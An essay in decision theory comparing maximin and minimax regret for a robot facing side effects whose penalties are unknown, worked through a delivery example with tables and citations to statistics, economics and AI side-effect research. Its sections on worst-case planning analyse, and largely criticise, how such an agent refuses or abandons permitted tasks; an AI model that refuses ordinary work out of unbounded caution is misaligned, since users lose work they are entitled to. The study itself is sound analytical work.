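# Maximin and minimax regret when the penalties on side effects are unknown

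## The decision problem and the two rules

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing when the chooser can list the possibilities but has no probabilities for them. Maximin selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Statisticians developed both rules between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, and econometricians now use minimax regret to design studies that guide public policy. In artificial intelligence, the rules bear on side effects, which are changes that a machine makes to the world while doing its task and that its designers never assigned a value. If a machine has a score for its task but none for something the task disturbs, ignoring the disturbance amounts to scoring it at zero.

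Suppose a robot has to make a delivery, and the direct route crosses a kind of ground it has never encountered. Crossing is worth 10 to the user, leaving aside any effect on the ground, and disturbs one unit of that ground. A detour over familiar ground takes longer, so it is worth only 6, but it disturbs none of the unknown ground. The robot can also stay put, which is worth 0. The unknown ground might be gravel, a freshly sown seedbed, or loose soil that the owner would be glad to see trodden flat. Later sections use this example with and without the detour, because having a safe way to do the job changes what the rules recommend.

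### Terms and notation

A feature is a measurable property of the world, such as the time a delivery takes or the area of grass a robot drives over. A feature is novel if, when the agent first encounters it, nobody has specified its value to the user and the agent has not learned it. Its penalty weight, w, is the value the user loses per unit of change in the feature, in the same units as the value of the task. A negative w means the user welcomes the change. The uncertainty set contains every weight the agent treats as possible, without probabilities. If W is the largest possible penalty per unit and G the largest possible bonus, then w lies between −G and W.

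A plan tells the agent what to do in each state in which it may find itself. The technical name is a policy, and the standard setting for policies is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of choices that unfold over many steps. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, define an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent plans for. They also take rewards to be linear in features: the reward for a whole course of events is the amount of each feature times its weight, added up. With one novel feature, and a minus sign so that a positive weight is a cost, the value of a plan becomes

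U(plan, w) = V(plan) − w × effect(plan).

Here V(plan) is the expected total of everything the designer specified, and effect(plan) is the expected amount of change in the novel feature. For the robot, U is 10 − w for crossing and, whatever the value of w, 6 for the detour and 0 for staying put. Linearity is restrictive because it makes two trampled seedbeds exactly twice as bad as one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count it among the main limitations of their method.

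### Why training leaves the weight open

The robot cannot work out w from its training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why with the example of an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt and writes a reward that favours short routes and dirt paths. She never thinks of lava, and her training environment has none, but the robot later meets some. In the notation above, every plan available during training has effect(plan) = 0, so w × effect(plan) is zero and U equals V for every w. Lava weights of 1,000 and −1,000 therefore rank the training plans in the same order, and the robot cannot tell them apart through more training of the same kind.

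Their formal model leads to the same conclusion. It treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted, and assumes she is more likely to write a reward the higher the behaviour it produces in training scores under the true reward. Since no training behaviour touches lava, the true lava weight is always multiplied by zero and drops out of the calculation. If the agent's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, seeing Alice's reward does not change its belief about the lava weight.

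This difficulty is more severe than the usual one in learning values from behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions typically make the observed behaviour optimal. The behaviour still normally rules out some reward functions, but it can't rule out any reward for a feature that was absent from every training situation.

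So any limit on w has to come from elsewhere. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) list three sources for the feasible reward set, their term for the uncertainty set: bounds that a user or expert states in advance, the user's answers to questions, and constraints from watching the user act. Watching helps only if the agent has seen the user deal with the feature. For ground that is new to the robot, only stated bounds and questions remain.

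### The two rules

Maximin looks up the least favourable weight for each plan and compares the results:

maximin: choose the plan with the largest value of min over w of U(plan, w).

Minimax regret needs one more step. For a given weight, the regret of a plan is the value of the best plan under that weight minus the value of the plan chosen:

R(plan, w) = [max over all plans p of U(p, w)] − U(plan, w).

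minimax regret: choose the plan with the smallest value of max over w of R(plan, w).

Regan and Boutilier describe the second rule as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward function that makes the agent's shortfall as large as possible. The adversary also picks the policy that would have been best under that reward. A policy therefore has a shortfall under a given weight only if another available policy would have done better under that weight.

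A small case shows how the arithmetic runs. Leave out the detour, and suppose the user is sure that the unknown ground is worth nothing to trample and costs at most 15 a unit to repair, so that w lies between 0 and 15. The values of the two remaining plans at the ends of that range are:

| Value | w = 0 | w = 15 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

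An entry's regret is the highest value in its column minus the entry. The highest value is 10 in the first column and 0 in the second.

| Regret | w = 0 | w = 15 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under maximin, the robot stays where it is, because its worst payoff in the first table is 0 if it stays and −5 if it crosses. Under minimax regret, it crosses, because its largest regret in the second table is 5 if it crosses and 10 if it stays. The regret of 5 occurs if the robot crosses and the ground turns out to matter. The regret of 10 occurs if it stays and the ground turns out not to matter. The first table doesn't show this second loss, because it scores an undelivered parcel as 0.

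Two columns, one for each end of the range of w, are enough even though w may take any value in between. A plan's value is linear in w, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Its regret is the maximum of several linear functions minus another linear function, which is convex in w, so regret is highest at one end too.

In the tables, the robot must pick a single plan. If it can randomise, as policies in an MDP can, maximin still selects staying at home, but minimax regret selects crossing with probability two thirds. This lowers the largest regret from 5 to 10/3, which is the regret at both ends of the range.

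If the true weight is in the range, maximin guarantees the user at least 0, and minimax regret with outright choices guarantees that no other plan could have beaten the robot's by more than 5. Neither guarantee covers a weight outside the range.

### Averaging over the weights

The more familiar way to handle an unknown quantity is to put a probability distribution on it, called a prior, and choose the plan with the highest average value. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a distribution over reward functions.

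The theoretical case for averaging is strong, and much of it comes from Wald, who made the minimax rule famous. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he proved that under very general conditions the procedures that are best on average for some prior, together with the limits of such procedures, form a complete class. This means that for any procedure outside the class, one inside it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. He also showed that a minimax procedure is usually best on average for a particularly unfavourable prior. To see this in the tables above, suppose that w is either 0 or 15, and let q be the probability of 15. Crossing is then worth 10 − 15q on average, so staying put is better if q is above two thirds and crossing is better if q is lower. Each rule's choice is therefore the best on average for some values of q.

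It is hard to say whose opinion the prior should represent. Wald thought that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does, the experimenter usually does not know it. This problem is more serious for a novel feature than in ordinary statistics, where data gradually correct a poor prior. Here the training data do not change the prior on w, so the robot decides by comparing the prior's mean with 10.

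A flat prior, with every weight in the range equally likely, still expresses an opinion, because its mean, (W − G)/2, depends on where the range ends. With a range from 0 to 15, the mean is 7.5 and crossing is worth 2.5 on average, so the robot crosses. With a range from 0 to 30, the mean is 15 and crossing is worth −5, so the robot stays. If the range is symmetric about zero, the mean is 0 however wide the range is, and the robot crosses as though the ground did not matter. An unbounded range has no flat probability distribution, and hence no mean. Taking the limit as both ends go to infinity does not help, because (W − G)/2 can converge to any value or to none, depending on how fast each end moves. A bell-shaped prior on an unbounded range does have a mean, but somebody has to choose its centre.

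Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also object that, because U is linear in w, planning on the average value is the same as planning with the average weight and so ignores the spread of possible weights. A robot certain that w is 2 and a robot that thinks −96 and 100 equally likely both value crossing at 8 and prefer it to the detour, which is worth 6. For the second robot, though, crossing will turn out to be worth either 106 or −90.

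A defender of averaging can reply that utility already accounts for a person's dislike of risk. If value is measured in utility, a gamble between 106 and −90 is worth 8 to the user, and there is no reason for extra caution. I find no flaw in this argument as theory.

It does assume that the probabilities are worth trusting, and two robots with equally weak grounds for their priors can reach opposite decisions. Leonard Savage, who believed in personal probability, admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) that "an aura of vagueness" surrounds many judgments of probability. He wrote that he might therefore prefer a different act from the one his own shaky probabilities favoured, provided its largest possible loss was certain and small. A worst-case rule needs no prior, but it depends on W and G instead.

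The choice between maximin and minimax regret arises only for someone who does not average over the possible penalties. Average regret is the average of the best attainable value minus the average value of the chosen plan. The first term is the same for every plan, so minimising average regret leads to the same plan as maximising average value.

### Where the rules came from

Wald dates the first outline of his theory to 1939 and its link with game theory to 1945. He defined a statistical procedure's risk in a given state of the world as its expected loss plus the cost of making observations, and called a procedure minimax if its highest risk across all states was as low as possible. If losses are treated as negative values, this rule is maximin. The experimenter plays a game against Nature, who picks the true state. Because the experimenter cannot see Nature's choice, Wald thought it "perhaps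 not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wished to do the experimenter harm, though he conceded that it hardly does.

Savage introduced the subtraction. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of how economists design studies for policy choice, credits the general minimax approach to Wald's book and to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In his own book, Savage defines the loss of an act as the income a person could have had by knowing the true state, minus the income the act brings. Others had proposed calling this quantity regret, a word he thought "charged with emotion". He reports that Wald always stated the rule for negative income, and that in conversation Wald regarded the version with the subtraction as Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. The two versions coincide when the best attainable income is zero in every state,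 which Wald considered typical. In the robot's first table, the best attainable value is 10 in one column and 0 in the other, and the two rules lead to different choices.

Regan and Boutilier remark that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it, and his text supports this. He wrote that the rule could not be defended categorically and was at best a rule of thumb, and in a preface dated 1971 he listed minimax rules among ill-founded statistical devices. He was much harsher about the version without the subtraction, which he called "utterly untenable for statistics", and he argued the point with an example involving a ladder.

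A ladder's owner suspects that it is defective. Replacing it is worth −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it is worth −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder, because −1 is better than −10. Now suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is wrong 1% of the time. If the ladder is defective, using it only if it passes is worth −1.09 on average. This is worse than −1, so under maximin the owner still replaces the ladder whatever the test shows. The same is true of any test that can ever pass a defective ladder. Under minimax regret, the owner follows the test, because replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, while following the test has an expected regret of 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it is sound.

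## Why worst-case planning tends to refuse to act

Under maximin, the robot's choice about the unknown ground depends only on the largest possible penalty, W. The worst value of crossing is 10 − W, so if there is no detour, crossing beats staying put only when W is below 10. If there is a detour, which is worth 6, the robot crosses only when W is below 4.

| Largest penalty W | Worst value of crossing | Choice without the detour | Choice with the detour |
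|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Cross | Cross |
| 8 | 2 | Cross | Detour |
| 15 | −5 | Stay put | Detour |
| No limit | No finite value | Stay put | Detour |

The detour is worth 6 whatever the weight, so crossing has the better worst case only if it is worth more than 6 at every weight in the uncertainty set. Under maximin, the robot therefore avoids disturbing the ground if the user would prefer the detour at even one weight.

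The same reasoning works for any plan. If a plan has task value V and changes the novel feature by an amount e, its worst value is V − W × e. It beats an effect-free plan worth V₀ when

W < (V − V₀) / e.

The right-hand side is the extra task value per unit of disturbance. Suppose the robot can also cut across a corner of the ground, which is worth 9 and disturbs 0.4 of a unit. With all four plans available, it crosses if W is below about 1.7, cuts the corner if W is between 1.7 and 7.5, and takes the detour if W is higher. For moderate values of W, the robot therefore reduces its disturbance gradually as W rises. It behaves exactly like a robot whose designer had set the penalty to W.

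### When nothing limits the penalty

Now suppose that nobody can supply W, so the uncertainty set includes every w from 0 upwards. The value of crossing, 10 − w, then has no finite worst case. The same is true of cutting the corner, and even of a plan that disturbs a thousandth of a unit. Because effect(plan) is an expected amount, it is also true of a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of touching the ground at all.

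Plans without novel effects keep their ordinary values, and even the worst of them now ranks above the most useful plan that has a novel effect. Maximin in effect bans novel effects, and task value matters only in choosing among the remaining plans. Raising the value of the delivery from 10 to 10 million would not change the robot's choice.

If no plan has a finite worst case, the rule cannot rank the plans. Suppose the robot is already standing on the unknown ground and wears it down even while idling. Then even staying put has no finite worst case, and a plan that disturbs a square metre ties with one that disturbs a hectare.

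A very large W has much the same effect as no W. With W at 1,000, the robot prefers the direct route to the detour only if the direct route disturbs less than 0.004 of a unit. An engineer who picks an enormous bound to be safe is, for most purposes, choosing the ban. The bound can also come from the method of calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst weight in a finite sample, so the largest weight they happen to draw serves as W.

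Some researchers want this kind of conservatism. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised learning agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of models of the world. A parameter controls the agent's pessimism by changing the size of that set. Given an assumption about the agent's class of models, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a sufficiently pessimistic agent causes no "unprecedented events". The designers need not know how to specify the precedents they care about. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, whereas the robot is uncertain about what a change is worth, but pessimism has a similar drawback in both cases. It discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter let their agent hand decisions to a mentor.

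### Avoidance and refusal

In the last column of the table, the robot takes the detour around the unknown ground, and the parcel always arrives. If the ground turns out to be worthless, the user has lost 4. The robot refuses to deliver the parcel only in the column without the detour, where the user loses 10 if the ground turns out to be worthless. It refuses when every useful plan has a worst-case value below 0. If nothing limits the penalties, this happens whenever every useful plan touches something novel.

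How often that happens depends on how many features are novel. Suppose there are 20 novel features, and each useful plan has an independent 50% chance of affecting each one. A given plan then has about a one in a million chance (1/2^20) of avoiding all 20. If the agent has 1,000 useful plans, the chance that at least one avoids them all is about one in a thousand. With 10 novel features, that chance would be 62%, and with 5, about 31 of the 1,000 plans would avoid them all. An agent in an unfamiliar place can easily encounter more than 20 features that its designer never assigned a penalty, most of them trivial.

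The count depends on its assumptions. If each plan has only a 10% chance of touching each feature, about 122 of the 1,000 plans miss all 20. Real plans also don't touch features independently, since a robot that keeps to a paved path avoids grass, soil and flowerbeds together. But an agent whose every movement makes noise, uses power and wears down the floor can't avoid those effects by choosing another path, and if nobody has set penalties for them, it will stay where it is.

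Limits on the individual penalties do not always prevent refusal, because the worst cases add up. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 before penalties and changes ten novel features by one unit each, with a penalty of at most 1.2 per unit on each feature. The route's worst value would be 8.8 if it changed only one of these features, but it is −2 with all ten, so a robot with no detour available does nothing. This worst case sets all ten penalties to their maximum at once. If the weights were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.2, their total would exceed 10 about once in 22,000 cases. Adding a low enough limit on the total weight would let the robot act, but somebody has to specify that limit.

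### Unknown benefits

The worst value of a plan, V − W × e, does not depend on G, the largest possible bonus. The robot therefore makes the same choice whether the best possibility is that the owner doesn't care about the unknown ground or that the owner wants it trodden flat. Suppose w lies between −1,000 and 11 and there is no detour. Crossing is then worth between −1 and 1,010. Under maximin the robot stays put, just as it would if w lay between 0 and 11. Lowering W from 11 to 9 would make it cross, but raising G to a million would not.

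Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives a similar example. Compared with a ban, permitting some new technology would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, and nobody can assign probabilities to either outcome. A regulator who follows maximin would ban it. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, observe that an agent built to avoid states it never encountered in training will avoid beneficial states as well as harmful ones.

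The one exception is a plan that removes something the user might value, such as moss from a wall. In the worst case, each unit removed was worth G, so G counts as a penalty. This makes the robot no bolder, because a possible bonus never raises the worst value of any plan.

### Why tossing a coin does not help

An agent that may randomise has more options than the plans on its list, because it can also choose between them at random. Savage credits the point to Wald and illustrates it with a reader in a rental library who can't choose between two detective stories and flips a coin. In some problems randomising improves the worst case, because it combines a plan that does badly in one state with a plan that does well there.

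Under maximin, the robot gains nothing by choosing at random between crossing and staying put. If it crosses with probability p and otherwise stays put, its lowest expected value is p × (10 − W), where W is the largest possible penalty weight. When W is 15, this is −5p, which is highest when p is 0. The weight that is worst for crossing is also worst for every mixture that includes crossing, so a mixture's worst-case value is a weighted average of the two plans' worst-case values and cannot exceed the higher of them.

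The result changes if the possible penalties are linked. Suppose there are two direct routes, each over a different unknown patch, and the owner has said that exactly one patch is a seedbed with a penalty of 15 and the other is worthless. Each route has a worst-case value of −5. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, it has an even chance of hitting the seedbed whichever patch that is, so the expected value is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and under maximin the robot goes. Without the owner's remark, both patches might be seedbeds, so the coin toss has a worst-case value of −5 and the robot stays. The robot goes in the first case because it knows that the patches are not both seedbeds, and it has no such information about features nobody has mentioned.

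### The case against maximin

The best-known attack on maximin is Harsanyi's (1975) reply to John Rawls, who had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would use the rule to choose its institutions. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* argues that the rule fails in ordinary life. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take up only by flying there. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you take the poor job, however unlikely the crash and however much you want the other job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

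Harsanyi traces the trouble to a failure of continuity. He thinks it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend wholly on a possible misfortune, no matter how small its probability. His traveller has accident statistics for air travel, while the robot has none for the unknown ground, but the objection still applies to the choice of the uncertainty set W. Suppose the designer is confident that the penalty on the ground is less than 9 a unit but can barely imagine a penalty of 11. A robot without a detour stays put if W includes 11 and crosses if it doesn't. Its decision depends entirely on whether the designer includes a possibility that they hardly believe in, because the robot treats every possibility in W alike.

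Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when its choice yields about as much expected utility as the best option available. The robot's problem meets this condition only when a detour is available. If the average weight is 3, crossing is worth 7 on average and the detour is worth 6, so choosing the detour gives up only 1. Without the detour, maximin yields 0 instead of an average of 7.

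Savage, who devised the ladder example, had already called the rule ultrapessimistic in his 1951 review of Wald's book, where he also said that nobody had offered a serious justification for it. The robot fits his description because, with W at 15 and no detour, it would ignore a free but slightly fallible seedbed sensor, just as the ladder's owner ignores the test.

Another criticism is that maximin is a poor rule even for the cautious. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares discusses maximising minimum expected utility, a rule that averages over ordinary risks and takes the worst case over everything else. In his example, the chooser faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must pick drawer A or drawer B. In the first box, drawer A holds a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of gaining $99,300, for an average of $3, while drawer B holds a sure $2. In the second box, drawer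 A has the same odds with a slightly bigger prize and averages $5, while drawer B holds a sure $10. The worst average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the rule selects drawer A, and the chooser has a 99% chance of losing $1,000.

The robot's task value V is also an average, so it can hide gambles in the same way. Imagine a second detour over familiar ground that has a 99% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of gaining 10,600. Its V is 7, so under maximin the robot prefers it to the plain detour worth 6. Maximin over w therefore protects the user only against a bad w. This is a weak argument for averaging over w instead, since a robot that averaged would accept the same gamble.

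Soares also considers a tennis match that has already finished. You know that a fully informed person would put the probability of either player's victory at 0 or 1, but not which. If you treat both values as possible and follow the rule, you refuse to bet on the player of your choice at a billion to one. You refuse because the billion appears only in the best case, which is also why the robot neglects G.

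He has two further objections, which don't hold equally well for the robot. One is that turning down a bet is itself a choice with consequences. That is right, and the tables above understate those consequences because they score an undelivered parcel at 0. If the parcel is medicine, staying put might be worth −50, and without a detour the robot would then cross for any W below 60. Part of the remedy for refusal is therefore to score inaction accurately, but if W has no limit, the robot won't cross whatever score inaction gets.

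Soares's other objection is that caution belongs in the utilities, which is the usual defence of averaging. But the robot doesn't have a utility for a trampled seedbed, so it can't apply this remedy. Soares allows that the worst-case rule can be a useful habit for people, who are overconfident and whose payoffs come in money or time rather than utility. A designer's hand-written reward is also a rough stand-in for utility, so this exception may fit the robot rather well.

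### The case for maximin

The strongest theoretical support comes from *Maxmin expected utility with a non-unique prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989). Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's ranking of acts, where an act assigns an outcome, possibly a lottery, to each state of the world. For the robot, the acts are its plans and the states are the possible weights. They require the ranking to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to place an act at least as high as another if it is at least as good in every state. Their two distinctive conditions concern mixtures, such as a coin toss between two acts.

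Certainty-independence requires that if a person prefers one act to another, mixing both in the same proportion with an act that has the same value in every state does not reverse the preference. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any act. Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The two seedbed routes show why Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the standard condition. The robot is indifferent between the routes because each has a worst value of −5. Mixing the first route with the second by a coin toss gives a worst value of 2.5, while mixing the second with itself leaves it at −5. Under the standard condition, the robot could not prefer the coin toss. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions it can, because each route does well in the state where the other does badly.

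They prove that a ranking meets all these conditions exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set C of probability distributions, the person ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over C. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, the ranking determines C uniquely. The theorem answers the objection that worst-case reasoning has no rational basis. The rule reduces to expected utility when C contains one distribution and to maximin when C contains every distribution.

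How much the theorem helps the robot depends on the size of C. If every distribution in C gives a weight of 1,000 a probability of at most 0.5% and puts the rest on 0, the average weight is at most 5, and crossing has a lowest expected value of 5. The robot then takes the detour if there is one and otherwise crosses, even though it treats a ruinous penalty as possible. If C instead holds every distribution over the same two weights, one of them gives 1,000 a probability of one, and the robot stays put when there is no detour. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) name this as a drawback of allowing arbitrary priors in statistics, since the set may include one that gives an extreme scenario probability one, and they propose a narrower set. The theorem recovers C from the preferences of a person whose preferences are settled, but an engineer has to choose C first, and the axioms provide no method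 for choosing it.

The axioms also don't support the ban on novel effects. Continuity requires that if the robot prefers the detour to staying put, and staying put to crossing, then a mixture of the detour and a small enough chance of crossing is still better than staying put. With unlimited penalties, no chance is small enough, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing leaves the mixture with no finite worst case. This objection is close to Harsanyi's, but it follows from the defenders' own axioms.

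Maximin can work with very little data when something else supplies a bound, as in an example from medical statistics. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use it to choose treatments over several stages. If the records contain no case of a given treatment in a given condition, they let the patient's next state follow any distribution over the states their model permits. The worst case is still finite because there are finitely many states and the final one has a known value. The robot's problem is the reverse, since it may know exactly what will happen to the ground but have no idea what that is worth.

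The practical defence of maximin is more modest. Sunstein takes up Rawls's view that maximin makes sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and faces outcomes under the other options that "one can hardly accept". Rawls considered it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Economists objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow it. Sunstein thinks they are mistaken, because their objection assumes probabilities that by hypothesis nobody has. His answer applies better to the robot, whose training gave it no information about w, than to Harsanyi's traveller.

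He is more troubled by cost. Removing a possible catastrophe usually costs a good deal, and when it costs nothing, advice to remove it is trivial. He imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards, each possibly catastrophic and none with a known probability. Paying to remove even one might leave nothing for lesser dangers that are far more likely. A robot can use up its task value in the same way. If a delivery is worth 10 and each detour around a patch of unknown ground reduces that by 4, three detours bring the value down to −2, and the robot refuses the delivery even though each detour was a sensible precaution.

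Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule sacrifices little. Suppose W is 1,000, G is 0 and the detour is open. The worst values are −990 for crossing and 6 for the detour, the best are 10 and 6, and caution loses the user at most 4. The robot should take the detour, since all of Sunstein's conditions hold. With W at 15 and no detour, the worst values are −5 for crossing and 0 for staying put, and caution gives up the whole delivery, so the case for staying put is weak. It is weaker still if G is 1,000. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein warns against regulation that gives up such "miracles", which may be a mirror image of worst cases.

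When W is 1,000 and there is no detour, Sunstein's conditions conflict, because the possible harm is grave but staying put is certain to lose the delivery. He thinks no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases and somebody has to use judgment. That judgment has to weigh what the user loses if the robot stays put, and the maximin formula has no term for that loss.

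## What minimax regret does with the same choice

Under minimax regret, the robot counts what the user loses if it stays put. Suppose there is no detour, crossing is worth b = 10 before any penalty, and w lies between 0 and W, with W above 10. As in the earlier tables, the largest regret is b for staying put, if the ground turns out to be worthless, and W − b for crossing, if the weight is W. A robot that must choose outright therefore crosses if

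W − b < b, or W < 2b.

Under minimax regret with b at 10, the robot crosses if W is below 20, instead of 10 under maximin. If the detour is open, the user loses at most 4 if the robot takes it and at most W − 4 if the robot crosses, so the robot crosses if W is below 8 instead of 4. In both cases the largest acceptable penalty doubles, because minimax regret rejects crossing only if the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, while maximin rejects it for any possible loss.

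Minimax regret tolerates larger possible penalties than maximin does, which helps when penalties add up. The direct route that changed ten novel features, with a penalty of up to 1.2 for each, had a worst case of −2, so the robot refused it under maximin. The largest regret of that route is only 2, compared with 10 for staying put, so under minimax regret the robot delivers the parcel. If the route changes twenty such features, the possible penalties total 24 and the largest regret of taking it is 14, so the robot stays put.

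The doubling is exact only when two plans compete. If the robot can also cut the corner, a route worth 9 that disturbs 0.4 of a unit, it crosses when W is below about 3.3, cuts the corner when W is between 3.3 and 17.5, and takes the detour when W is higher. Under maximin, these limits were 1.7 and 7.5. Removing the full crossing from the options would lower the upper limit to 15, which is an example of menu dependence.

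A user who minds damage more than a missed delivery can multiply the regret of wrongly crossing by K. The robot then crosses if K(W − b) < b, or W < b + b/K, so the limit on W falls from 20 towards maximin's 10 as K rises. Opocher reports that, with normally distributed data, testing a new policy at the usual 5% level amounts to weighting the regret of a mistaken adoption about 102 times as heavily as the regret of a missed improvement. With K at 102, the robot would cross only if W were below about 10.1.

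### Choosing at random

Now let the robot cross with probability p and otherwise stay put. Its expected regret is (1 − p)b if the ground is worthless and p(W − b) if the weight is W. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − p)b = p(W − b), which gives p = b/W.

This applies once W exceeds b, since crossing is better at every weight when W is below b. With W at 50, the robot crosses with probability 0.2, and its largest expected regret is 8. Without randomizing, its best choice was to stay put, with a largest regret of 10. If the detour is open, the robot mixes crossing with the detour, and b becomes the 4 units that crossing adds over the detour, so it crosses with probability 4/50, or 0.08.

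Tossing a coin between the two plans did not help under maximin, but it helps here because the plans have their largest regrets at opposite ends of the range. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result that minimax regret leads to a random choice whenever a chooser has two options and each is better in some possible state. Maximin leads to a random choice only for some sets of states.

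The coin does not need to carry any information about the ground. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, shows that a doctor with no relevant data can lower the maximum regret of a treatment decision by drawing a number at random and acting as if it were an estimate. This works because the doctor then makes either error with a probability between 0 and 1, instead of making one of them for certain.

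Randomising also removes the sudden switch at 20. As W rises from 10 to 20, 50 and 1,000, the probability of crossing falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. This partly meets Harsanyi's complaint about discontinuity. If the designer who could barely imagine a penalty of 11 adds it to the uncertainty set, the probability of crossing falls only from 1 to 0.91. But adding a barely imaginable penalty of 1,000 lowers it to 0.01, because the robot still takes no account of how unlikely the worst penalty is.

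### When the change might be welcome

Possible bonuses, which maximin ignored, now matter. Let w lie between −G and W. Staying put has its largest regret at w = −G, where crossing would have brought b + G, and the largest regret of crossing is still W − b. The robot that chooses outright crosses if W − b < b + G, which rearranges to

(W − G)/2 < b.

The left-hand side is the midpoint of the range. The robot behaves as if it knew that w was exactly halfway between the worst and the best possibility. For the robot that randomises, equating (1 − p)(b + G) with p(W − b) gives

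p = (b + G)/(W + G),

and a largest expected regret of (b + G)(W − b)/(W + G). This probability is above one half exactly when the midpoint is below b, so the outright chooser takes whichever option the randomising chooser favours.

| Range of w | Midpoint | Outright choice | Probability of crossing | Largest expected regret if randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7.5 | Cross | 0.67 | 3.3 |
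| 0 to 50 | 25 | Stay put | 0.20 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | Cross | 0.60 | 24 |
| −1,000 to 11 | −494.5 | Cross | 0.999 | 1 |
| −100 to 1,000 | 450 | Stay put | 0.10 | 99 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0 | Cross | 0.505 | 500 |

In the fourth row, the robot under maximin gives up a possible gain of 1,010 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Under minimax regret the robot goes, which is surely the right choice if the range is right. For the same reason, a regulator using minimax regret would permit the new technology in Sunstein's example.

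The midpoint is also the mean of a flat prior over the range. When the only options are crossing and staying put, a robot that minimises maximum regret without randomising therefore makes the same choice as one that averages over a flat prior. It doesn't need to treat the flat prior as a belief, but its choice still depends on where the range ends. The midpoint also minimises maximum regret when the task is to give a single estimate of w and the loss is squared error. Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains this result for predicting an average that is known only to lie in an interval.

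Counting bonuses also creates a problem that maximin did not have. With W at 50 and no bonus, the outright chooser stays put. If its designer cannot rule out a bonus of 31, the robot drives over the ground, even though there is no new evidence that it would do less damage. A manufacturer could therefore make the robot bolder just by raising its estimate of how pleased some owners might be.

### The same formula in treatment choice

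Charles Manski, an econometrician, derived this fraction for a health planner instead of a robot. In the version given by Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the planner has two treatments, A and B, and wants the best average outcome. All the planner knows is that the average lies between L_A and U_A if everyone receives A, and between L_B and U_B if everyone receives B. If everyone must have the same treatment, the planner chooses A when U_B − L_A is less than U_A − L_B, which is the same as choosing the interval with the higher midpoint. If the planner can divide the population, the share that receives B is

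(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

For the robot, A is staying put, with both bounds at 0, and B is crossing, with bounds b − W and b + G. The share becomes (b + G)/(W + G).

Manski's planner has incomplete knowledge because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under the treatment they did not receive. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives an example from records of young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them and gave the other 89% sentences without confinement. In the confined group, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% in the other group. The planner must choose one sentence for everybody and assumes nothing about how either group would have fared under the other sentence.

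If judges confined everyone, the share who did not offend again could be anywhere from 3% to 92%, because the records cover only 11% of the cases. If judges confined no one, it would be between 36% and 47%. The midpoints of these intervals are 47% and 42%. The largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so a planner using minimax regret confines everyone, even though the confined offenders in the records did worse. A planner using maximin confines no one, because the worst case is then 36% rather than 3%.

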